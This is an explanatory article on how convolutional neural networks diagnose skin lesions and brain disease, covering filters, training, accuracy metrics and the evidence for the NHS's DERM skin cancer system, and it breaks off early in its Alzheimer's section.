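# Convolutional neural networks in the diagnosis of skin lesions, Alzheimer's disease and lung cancer, and the problem of their opacity

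## How a convolutional network turns an image into a diagnosis

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and turns the resulting patterns into a probability for each of several classes. CNNs became the dominant method in computer vision after striking results in the 2012 ImageNet competition to recognise objects in photographs, and medical researchers soon took them up. In medicine, the input may be a photograph of a mole, a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain or a computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest, and the classes may simply be "malignant" and "benign".

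A dermatologist who finds a mole suspicious can point to its irregular border, but a CNN returns only a number, such as 0.87. People can inspect every number inside the network and still be unable to say why it gave that answer for that image, a problem usually called opacity. A common argument is that clinicians should not act on such an output unless they are also shown something that lets them check it against the image or the patient. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the networks work and what their accuracy figures mean.

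### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid, typically 3×3. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial for radiologists, describes the basic operation. The program lays the filter over one spot on the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, the feature map. The program then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

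Take a patch of 6×6 pixels at the left edge of a dark mole, with pale skin at brightness 200 and the mole at 60, and a filter that subtracts the right-hand column from the left-hand one:

```
patch                       filter       feature map
200 200 200 200  60  60     1  0 -1      0   0  420  420
200 200 200 200  60  60     1  0 -1      0   0  420  420
200 200 200 200  60  60     1  0 -1      0   0  420  420
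200 200 200 200  60  60                  0   0  420  420
200 200 200 200  60  60
200 200 200 200  60  60
```

Where all nine pixels are skin, the left column contributes 3 × 200 = 600 and the right column subtracts 600, giving 0. Where the left column covers skin and the right column covers the mole, the result is 600 − 180 = 420. The filter therefore detects vertical borders between light and dark. The entry at row i and column j of the feature map is the sum, over all filter positions m and n, of I(i+m, j+n) × K(m, n), where I is the image and K is the filter. A 3×3 filter fits into a 6×6 patch in only 4×4 positions, so the map is slightly smaller than the patch. Designers usually add a rim of zeros around the image to prevent this.

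The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the filter's output. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: f(x) = max(0, x). At the right edge of the mole, where dark changes to light, the filter above would produce −420, which ReLU would turn into 0. A second filter with the signs reversed would detect that edge instead. Without a nonlinear step, stacking more layers would add nothing, because together they would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

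The filter uses the same nine numbers at every position in the image. This "weight sharing" lets it detect a border wherever one occurs and greatly reduces the number of parameters. A unit connected to every pixel of a 299×299 greyscale image would need 89,401 weights of its own, compared with the filter's nine.

A pooling layer then shrinks the map. The usual version, max pooling, divides the map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. The 4×4 map above becomes a 2×2 map with 0 in the left column and 420 in the right. If the edge of the mole were one pixel further to the right, the feature map would change but the pooled map would not. Pooling therefore gives the network some tolerance to small shifts, but it loses information about precise position.

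A convolutional layer has many filters and produces one feature map for each. The next layer's filters run over all of those maps, so they respond to combinations of edges rather than to pixels. Each of their outputs also depends on a larger area of the original image. With two stacked 3×3 layers, that area is a 5×5 patch, and pooling enlarges it faster. Early layers tend to respond to generic features such as edges, while later layers tend to respond to patterns more specific to the task.

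The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. These layers combine the final maps into one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the scores are 1 for melanoma, 3 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth). Softmax gives about 11%, 84% and 4%. These values are commonly called probabilities, but softmax guarantees only that they add up to 100%. Researchers have to check against data whether they are calibrated, meaning that lesions scored at 11% for melanoma turn out to be melanoma 11% of the time.

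### Training

The edge filter above was chosen by hand for illustration, but the filters of a working CNN start as random numbers, or as numbers copied from an earlier network, and training adjusts them. In older methods of computer analysis in radiology, researchers instead defined measurements such as texture in advance and fed them to a conventional classifier.

The procedure needs images with known labels. For each image the program computes the class probabilities and compares them with the label by means of a loss function. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the lesion in the example is an ordinary mole, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If it is a melanoma, the loss is −ln 0.11, about 2.2. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output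 and calculates, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w := w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In practice, the program averages over a small batch of images before each step and repeats the cycle many thousands of times, adjusting millions of weights.

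The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability. The network can therefore learn to use any pattern in the images that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease.

A network with millions of adjustable weights and perhaps a few thousand training images can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in those images and then does worse on new patients. More data is the best remedy, but medical images with expert labels are expensive. Developers also rotate, flip and crop the training images so that the network never gets quite the same input twice, and they switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout) to make it less dependent on particular weights.

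Developers split their data into three sets to detect overfitting. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to guide choices that training does not make, such as the number of layers or which version of the network to keep. The test set should be used only once, at the end. Yamashita and colleagues warn that choosing among versions by their validation scores leaks information about the validation set into the model, so those scores overstate its performance. If information about the test cases also leaks into the model, a problem called data leakage, the final score becomes unreliable too. These terms can confuse readers of medical papers, because "validation" in medicine usually means the final check of a finished model, which is called testing in machine learning.

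### Borrowed filters and three-dimensional scans

Most medical networks begin as networks pretrained on everyday photographs, typically the 1.4 million images of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 categories of object. Developers then continue the training on medical images. In *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, for instance, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took a network pretrained in this way and adjusted all its layers using pictures of skin disease.

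Transfer learning depends on the assumption that features learned from one large collection of images carry over to another. This is plausible for edges and simple textures, which appear in pictures of both dogs and moles. Developers replace the final layers, which sort images into ImageNet's categories, and then either freeze the remaining filters or fine-tune the network by letting some or all of them change. Fine-tuning is more common in radiology because scans look so unlike photographs. It is unclear how much this difference reduces performance. *DINO-MX* (2025) notes that networks pretrained on natural images can reach state-of-the-art results on medical tasks after suitable fine-tuning, but leaves open whether pretraining on medical images would do better.

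A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices made up of voxels, which are pixels with depth, so filters built for flat colour pictures cannot be applied to it directly. One solution is to feed the network flat cuts through the same spot at different angles. Yamashita and colleagues describe a system for lung nodules that took up to nine cuts of each candidate nodule, processed each cut in its own stream of layers, and merged the streams at the end. Another solution is to use three-dimensional filters. A 3×3×3 filter, which has 27 weights, moves through the volume in all directions and can detect structures that extend across slices.

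Three-dimensional filters use more of the information in a scan, but they need more memory, and filters pretrained on photographs must be adapted before they can be used in three dimensions. Labelled examples are also scarce. A scan of 300 slices at 512×512 pixels holds nearly 79 million voxels, but with one diagnosis per patient it counts as a single labelled example. *Union is strength*, a study of brain scans in dementia, identifies the combination of few training samples and many learnable weights as the major problem in training such models.

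### How to score a diagnosis

Researchers judge a network's diagnoses against a reference standard, a finding they treat as the truth, such as a biopsy result. Some reference standards are weaker than others. If the standard is a dermatologist's opinion, a network is counted as right when it repeats the dermatologist's mistakes and wrong when it corrects them. For this reason, Esteva and colleagues called their results on dermatologist-labelled images inconclusive and relied on biopsy-proven cases for the main comparison. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, raised the same concern in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Its committee saw a risk of bias in one study because a single dermatologist had supplied the diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy.

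To turn a network's probability into a clinical decision, someone has to pick a threshold, and every lesion scoring at or above it counts as suspicious. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Neither figure means much alone, because a developer can obtain almost any value of one by giving up enough of the other.

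Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely a lesion is to be harmless once the system has cleared it. This is the negative predictive value, the share of cases called healthy that really are healthy. The positive predictive value is the share of cases called diseased that really are diseased. Both depend on how common the disease is among the people tested.

According to NICE, only about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK turn out to be cancer. Suppose 1,000 such patients, with one lesion each, are assessed by a system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. These values are close to those in NICE's guidance on one such system, which discusses a sensitivity of 95% and an economic model with a specificity of 42%. Individual studies found higher specificities, from 45% to 73%.

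| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the lesion | 57 | 564 | 621 |
| System clears the lesion | 3 | 376 | 379 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The system finds 57 of the 60 cancers and misses 3. It clears 376 of the 940 benign lesions. Its negative predictive value is therefore 376/379, or 99.2%, compared with 94% for calling every lesion benign, because 940 of the 1,000 are benign. The system thus lowers the chance of cancer in a cleared lesion from 6% to 0.8%. Its positive predictive value is 57/621, or 9%, so about ten in eleven flagged patients do not have cancer.

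Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading here. The system scores 43%, while a rule that calls every case benign scores 94% but finds no cancer.

The predictive values also depend on how common cancer is among the lesions tested. If half of the 1,000 lesions were cancers, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 475 cancers found, 25 missed and 200 benign lesions cleared, and the negative predictive value would fall to 200/225, or 89%. A test set with many cancers can therefore be useful for estimating sensitivity and specificity, but its predictive values do not apply to a clinic where cancer is rare. Small samples also make the estimates less certain. If a study contains only 60 cancers and the system finds 57, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 86% to 98%.

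Because sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that covers all thresholds. They move the threshold from 0 to 1, plot sensitivity against specificity, and take the area under the curve (AUC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign lesions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cancer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing networks, but because it measures only ranking, a clinic cannot tell from it which threshold to use, how many patients it would send for biopsy at that threshold, or whether a score of 0.4 means a 40% risk.

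Published studies often leave out the figures a clinic would need. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies of diagnosis from ordinary photographs of the mouth. Of these, 85% reported accuracy, 80% sensitivity, 44% specificity and 31% AUC. Only 17% gave confidence intervals.

Even a complete set of performance figures describes only the patients on whom the network was tested. If researchers split one hospital's images at random into training and test sets, both sets come from the same machines, staff and population, and the network may owe part of its score to features of that hospital. An external test uses patients from places or scanners that supplied no training data. It is harder and more informative, though a good result at a second hospital does not guarantee one at a third. Ansari, Faraji and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of transformer-based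 architectures in medical image analysis*, reviewed 128 studies from 2021 to 2026, most of them on newer designs than the CNN, and found that relatively few reported performance on external data. They warn that a model that does well at one site may do significantly worse at another.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

Those newer designs are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and, in a step called self-attention, computes how much every other patch should contribute to each patch's updated description. This lets it relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, whereas a CNN starts with small neighbourhoods and combines them over successive layers. A transformer also has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, an assumption built into the CNN's design.

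By 2026 transformers had spread widely through medical imaging research but had not replaced CNNs. Ansari and colleagues found the most convincing gains in hybrids that use convolution for local detail and attention for wider context. CNNs remained competitive where data were scarce or the decisive features were local. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier comparisons on small and medium-sized medical datasets. In one of these, on cervical cells, fine-tuned CNNs beat a compact transformer when no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Adoption differs by field. In the studies of mouth photographs, 91% used CNNs and 20% used transformers, including some that used both, and most of the transformer studies date from 2024 onwards. *A systematic review of machine learning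 approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found transformers in only 9% of 213 studies, though they were the fastest-growing category.

The other change is in pretraining. Large image models such as DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from vast collections of images without human labels, and developers then adapt them to medical tasks. *MedFuse* cites good results for such models on tasks from mammography screening to skin lesions. Models trained only on medical images have been slower to appear. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of curated data caused by cost, privacy and regulation.

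None of this has made the networks easier to understand. Self-attention produces weights that researchers can display over the image, and *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* claims that medical experts find these displays easy to interpret because they concentrate on relevant parts of the lung. But a display can be easy to interpret and still be a poor guide to how the network reached its answer. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that transformers have explainability problems similar to those of CNNs. It found that, on four medical datasets, attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM, a common method of making heat maps, but worse than methods designed specifically for transformers, and that their value varies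 with the context. For lung nodules, *Multi-view attention-based deep learning for benign–malignant classification of pulmonary nodules* cautions that the regions a network learns to give weight to may not be the lesion.

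## Networks that diagnose skin lesions

Doctors diagnose skin cancer mainly by looking, so a photograph holds much of the evidence they use. The common forms are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which arise in the outer layer of the skin. Melanoma, which arises in pigment cells, accounts for under 5% of skin cancers in the United States but about 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to Esteva and colleagues. Five-year survival falls from over 99% for melanomas found at the earliest stage to about 14% at the latest. Overall sensitivity does not reflect melanoma's greater danger, because it counts a missed melanoma the same as a missed basal cell carcinoma.

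### What a dermatologist sees

A melanoma often looks asymmetrical to the naked eye, with a ragged border and several shades of colour, and the patient may have noticed it changing. These signs aren't decisive, because a benign seborrhoeic keratosis can also be dark and irregular, and an early melanoma can be small and even. Dermatologists therefore use a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light that suppresses glare from the skin's surface and shows the pigment and blood vessels just beneath. A regular brown mesh suggests an ordinary mole. An uneven mesh, streaks at the edge or a blue-white haze suggests melanoma, and branching vessels suggest basal cell carcinoma. The dermatologist can also feel the lesion, ask about its history and compare it with the patient's other moles.

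If doubt remains, a doctor removes all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. This biopsy is a firm reference standard because the pathologist sees the cells, which neither the dermatologist nor the network can see. Pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline moles, but the larger problem is that doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them. If a test set contains only biopsied lesions, its benign cases look more suspicious than most benign lesions. If it also includes ordinary moles, the diagnosis for most of them has to come from a dermatologist's opinion instead of a biopsy.

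### The first contests with dermatologists

Esteva and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in 2017. They used Inception v3, a CNN from Google, and 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. Only 3,374 of the images were dermoscopic, and the rest were ordinary clinical photographs.

Dermatologists had arranged the diseases in a tree with three main branches: benign lesions, malignant lesions, and conditions that are not growths. Training on only the three branches would have grouped diseases that look very different, while training on all 2,032 diseases would have left many of them with too few images. The researchers' algorithm worked down the tree and stopped dividing a branch once it held fewer than 1,000 images, which produced 757 training classes. To calculate the probability of a broader category, the program added the probabilities of the classes beneath it. For example,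 if three kinds of melanoma received 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the probability of melanoma was 0.40. The network trained on the finer classes sorted lesions into nine groups with 55.4% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for a network trained directly on the nine groups.

For the main comparison, the researchers used biopsy-proven images and three narrower tasks:

| Task | Malignant images | Benign images | Total | Dermatologists |
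|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, photographs | 65 | 70 | 135 | 25 |
| Melanoma or ordinary mole, photographs | 33 | 97 | 130 | 22 |
| Melanoma or ordinary mole, dermoscopy | 71 | 40 | 111 | 21 |

For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three tasks. Each dermatologist's answers gave a single point of sensitivity and specificity, and most of these points lay below the network's curve. On larger sets of 707, 225 and 1,010 images, which the dermatologists did not read, the AUC changed by less than 0.03.

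A point below the curve means that, at some threshold, the network would have matched that dermatologist's sensitivity with higher specificity, but a clinic has to fix its threshold before it sees patients. The tests were also easier for the network than work in a clinic would be. The researchers knew that every lesion in a given test came from one branch of the tree, so the program ignored the other classes. They also removed blurred and distant pictures from the test sets. Between a quarter and two thirds of the lesions were malignant, compared with about 6% of urgent referrals in the UK. The dermatologists could not touch the lesion, question the patient or look at the rest of the skin. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that real diagnosis draws on such context and called for tests in clinical practice.

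In 2018 Haenssle and colleagues measured how much some of that context helps doctors. According to *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, they trained a later version of the same design, Inception v4, on more than 100,000 dermoscopic images and compared it with 58 dermatologists. The dermatologists first judged the dermoscopic images alone, then again with clinical information and further photographs. Their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9% and their specificity from 71.3% to 75.7%, though only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. The network's specificity was significantly higher than the dermatologists' at both stages.

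Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial product from the German company FotoFinder, also uses a modified Inception v4. It helps doctors decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a test of the network against 64 dermatologists on 100 images. The network had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 68.8%. The dermatologists reached 77.1% and 69.5% from dermoscopy alone, and 84.2% and 69.4% with close-up photographs and case notes. Because the specificities are similar, a difference in the threshold for calling a lesion malignant does not fully explain the gap in sensitivity.

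Public image collections have made such comparisons easier to repeat, because researchers can test networks on the same pictures. The largest source is the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose archive supplied some of the images of biopsy-proven moles and melanomas that Esteva and colleagues used. Codella and colleagues combined several networks and tested them on 100 lesions from the 2016 ISIC collection. Their system had a specificity of 62%, against 59% for eight dermatologists. The pictures in shared collections may contain rulers and ink markings that a network can learn to use as cues.

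### Harder cases and newer models

Anriot and colleagues published a more realistic comparison of physicians and AI in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. They deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. They tested a first-generation CNN and two versions of PanDerm, a large pretrained model, or foundation model. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used clinical photographs and patient information. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that 652 physicians took part, using a bank of 1,117 cases. The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

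| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient information | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopy alone | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

The older CNN did worse than the average physician, which was very different from the results of the 2017 and 2018 comparisons. PanDerm closed most of the gap to the experts, but the version given more information did worse than the version given less. Haenssle's dermatologists, by contrast, had improved when they received more information.

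PanDerm looks stronger on the simpler question of whether a lesion is malignant. The dermoscopy version had an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 94%, against 0.78 and 65% for the combined judgement of the human readers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70%. The model therefore missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions at the threshold the researchers used. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

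Prospective studies, which recruit patients before making the diagnoses, show less dramatic results. HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues of 11 such studies with more than 2,500 patients. AI systems had a pooled sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6% for melanoma, not significantly different from dermatologists' 78.6% and 75.2%. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because doctors had already selected the lesions they suspected were melanoma.

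### Performance on darker skin

Researchers usually record skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very fair skin that always burns, to type VI, the most deeply pigmented. Most training images show light skin. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images of lesions with diagnoses confirmed by pathology, with light and dark skin about equally represented. They tested three existing networks on these images, and all three did worse on types V and VI than on types I and II. Further training on the diverse images narrowed the gap, which suggests that the original training data largely caused it.

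*Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* describes a phone app for 40 types of skin lesion that Pangti and colleagues tested on patients of colour. The app's first suggestion was correct in 75.1% of cases in the clinic, close to the 76.9% it had achieved on stored photographs. These figures do not show whether the app is as accurate on dark skin as on light.

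Skin cancer is uncommon in people with dark skin. According to NICE, people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, so even a large study will include few cancers in these groups. Melanomas in these patients are also more likely to be on the palms or soles, and some systems, including the one the NHS now uses, do not accept pictures of those sites.

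### DERM, from photograph to discharge

That system is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. The example of 1,000 referrals in the previous section used DERM's sensitivity and specificity. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Skin Analytics, confirm that DERM is built on convolutional neural networks.

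DERM assesses skin lesions after a general practitioner has made an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes a picture with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens and uploads it. DERM then assigns one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma (a cancer still confined to the outer layer of skin), actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun damage), atypical mole, or benign. If more than one label fits, it returns the most serious. Patients with a benign label leave the urgent pathway. For any other label, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. The algorithm does not change as it processes new patients. NICE gives the price as £30 per referral.

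DERM cannot assess lesions on palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, or those hidden by hair. In data the company gave NICE from services already using the system, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. A dermatologist can assess many of these from photographs.

Regulators have allowed DERM more independence over time. Hospitals first used it as an aid to clinical decisions. In April 2022 it received UK approval for autonomous use, and it now also has a European certificate in Class III, the category for the highest-risk medical devices. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". That phrase refers to individual decisions, since the NHS requires hospitals to monitor the system's overall performance.

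### The evidence on DERM's accuracy

Marsden and colleagues ran their trial at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London between February 2020 and August 2021. Dermatologists assessed each lesion remotely, as they normally would, and DERM independently analysed a smartphone picture of it. The main analysis covered 789 lesions in 622 patients. Sixty-seven of the lesions were cancers: 46 basal cell carcinomas, 13 squamous cell carcinomas and 8 melanomas. The researchers accepted a cancer diagnosis only from pathology, but most of the benign lesions had no biopsy, so for those they used a dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard.

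| | Cancers found, of 67 | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, remotely | 65 | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% |
| DERM, trial setting | 61 | 91.0% (80.9–96.3) | 83.2% |
| DERM, setting used in live services | 63 | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% |

The trial's main finding was that DERM correctly spared more harmless lesions from biopsy or urgent review than the dermatologists did. The researchers had set DERM's threshold to match the 91.46% sensitivity they expected of dermatologists from earlier literature, but the dermatologists in the trial were more sensitive than that. At the setting closer to actual practice, which the researchers analysed afterwards, DERM lost most of its advantage in specificity and still found two fewer cancers than the dermatologists. The trial included only 67 cancers, so this difference of two could be due to chance.

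These specificities also overstate how many patients DERM would discharge. In the trial, a benign lesion counted as correctly classified even if DERM labelled it precancerous or atypical, but the NHS refers patients with those labels to a dermatologist.

At the setting used in the trial, DERM labelled one of the eight melanomas benign. The dermatologist also mistook it for an injured cluster of blood vessels. But the dermatologists still sent all eight melanoma patients for an urgent biopsy or to a specialist clinic, whereas a benign label leads to discharge when DERM is used autonomously. The analysis also excluded three melanomas and four squamous cell carcinomas because they had no usable picture, were on a scar or were too large for the lens.

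A larger study by Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals already using DERM. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, the system's sensitivity for melanoma was between 95% and 100%. The range covers two versions of the algorithm because the company changed it partway through, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out under the same title. In their reply, *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) argue for continued monitoring because such devices can do worse in practice than in trials.

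In the company's own data from April 2020 to November 2023, sensitivity was 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but NICE notes that only 27,747 had been assessed in hospital with a recent version and had a final outcome suitable for the calculation.

Evidence on specificity is much less consistent. In a trial that compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person, sensitivities were similar (96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for the dermatologists), but DERM's specificity was 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. A newer version, DERM+, had a specificity of 24.4% in a study that HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes. Its sensitivity was 93.7% for melanoma (it missed about eight of 126) and at least 99% for the other two cancers. Doctors had chosen to biopsy all the lesions in this study, so the benign ones were unusually hard to distinguish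 from cancer, and the specificity is a poor guide to how DERM+ would perform on ordinary referrals.

NICE's assessors estimated that adding a second reader, a clinician who checks the cases DERM would discharge, would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In the hospitals that Thomas and colleagues studied, however, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At these rates, second readers would find about two more of the 60 cancers among the 1,000 referrals in the previous section, and would overturn 150 to 190 of DERM's 379 discharges. The estimates come from different services, so this calculation is only rough, but it explains why hospitals save much less time when a clinician reviews every discharge.

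### Conditional approval

In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use in the NHS for three years while the company collects more evidence. NHS England, which welcomed the decision, said NICE's committee had at first proposed only further research. NICE attached conditions, including regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and a second read by a healthcare professional for patients with black or brown skin. It also wants to know how many referrals, appointments and biopsies DERM would avoid compared with dermatologists reading photographs alone. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

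The requirement for a second read reflects how few patients with dark skin have taken part in DERM's trials. Only 13 of the 622 patients in Marsden's main analysis had skin of type V or VI, and the trial against in-person dermatologists had no black participants. More recent company data showed no missed cancers in people with these skin types, but NICE considered the numbers too small. Even if a system finds all ten cancers in a sample, its true miss rate could still be about one in four. Skin Analytics counters that clinicians are less accurate on black and brown skin and more often place these patients on long routine waiting lists. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes better data on this group essential for any permanent recommendation.

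For other patients, NHS England advises hospitals to consider a second read when they first introduce DERM, and says they can move to autonomous use once they have confidence in how it works locally. Patients must consent before DERM analyses their pictures. In a statement printed in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, however, the British Association of Dermatologists recommended that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist until more evidence is available.

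### Autonomous use at scale

The largest published account of discharge without review comes from a study that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented at a 2026 dermatology congress in Vienna. HealthDay (2026) identifies the system only as a Class III AI device, but Skin Analytics says that only DERM fits that description. Across two hospital sites, 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway, and 86% of patients consented to autonomous decisions. The system classified 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge, and after exclusions 31% and 25% were discharged. Dermatologists reading photographs discharged a further 24% and 25%.

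Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care, and the researchers estimated a saving of 2,851 clinician hours. The comparison groups came from other care pathways, so differences between the patients may explain some of these gains.

False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no harm to patients within the available follow-up. This is only partly reassuring, because patients whom the system discharges usually have no biopsy. A missed cancer is therefore found only if the patient returns or another doctor notices it, which may take months or years. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

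Within a week of the congress, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would begin using DERM from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. The company says that 25 trusts already use the system and that it has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers. It expects the three-year programme to free 13,500 consultant hours a year by discharging up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that the same announcement also gives this share as up to 40%.

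Skin Analytics also says that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". The second figure appears to be a negative predictive value. If so, one in 200 cleared lesions is a cancer, as far as the company's monitoring can detect. Stanciuc cites a report by the consultancy Edge Health in which DERM correctly ruled out melanoma in 99.8% of cases, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists in face-to-face checks, at a similar rate of disease. Such figures depend heavily on how rare the disease is. In Marsden's trial only eight of 789 lesions were melanomas, so a rule that never diagnosed melanoma would have been right 99.0% of the time.

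The company has also obtained certification for DERM Zero, which uses ordinary smartphone photographs taken without a dermoscopic lens. Skin Analytics (2026) intends it for pharmacies, general practices and other settings outside hospital. The trials of DERM described above used dermoscopic images, so they do not establish how accurate DERM Zero is on ordinary photographs. IBTimes Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* reports that researchers led by Northwestern Medicine tested ten unrelated consumer phone apps on 193 clinical photographs. None met the targets of flagging 90% of worrying lesions and clearing 80% of benign ones, and one app missed all 20 melanomas.

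### What the clinician and the patient receive

Marsden and colleagues describe DERM's output as a suspected diagnosis and a matching referral recommendation. It does not identify the border, colour or pattern that led to the diagnosis. Another developer's app, included in the review that covers Pangti's study, reports an estimated probability of melanoma and provides a heat map, which marks the parts of the image said to have led to the answer.

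If DERM labels a lesion as melanoma, the dermatologist who receives the case can still check the photograph for the usual signs. In autonomous use, no clinician checks a benign label against the image before the patient leaves the urgent pathway. The patient receives the result, with advice to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes or causes concern.

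## Networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life. The disease kills nerve cells slowly, and many patients first pass through mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a stage at which tests show a deficit but the person does not have dementia. Some people with MCI later develop Alzheimer's dementia, some develop another dementia, and others remain stable.

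Researchers have trained CNNs to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) from healthy people, and to predict which people with MCI will get worse. Prediction would be the most useful, because doctors can often recognise established dementia without a network. But most studies attempt the first task, which is the easiest.

### What the scans show

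The networks usually take a T1-weighted MRI scan as input, which shows the anatomy of the brain. As brain cells die in Alzheimer's disease, the tissue shrinks and the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain expand. The hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories, shrinks early and severely. The damage extends to other parts of the temporal lobe and to the parietal and frontal lobes. However, healthy brains also shrink with age, and other dementias can affect the hippocampus, so a small hippocampus doesn't prove that a patient has Alzheimer's.

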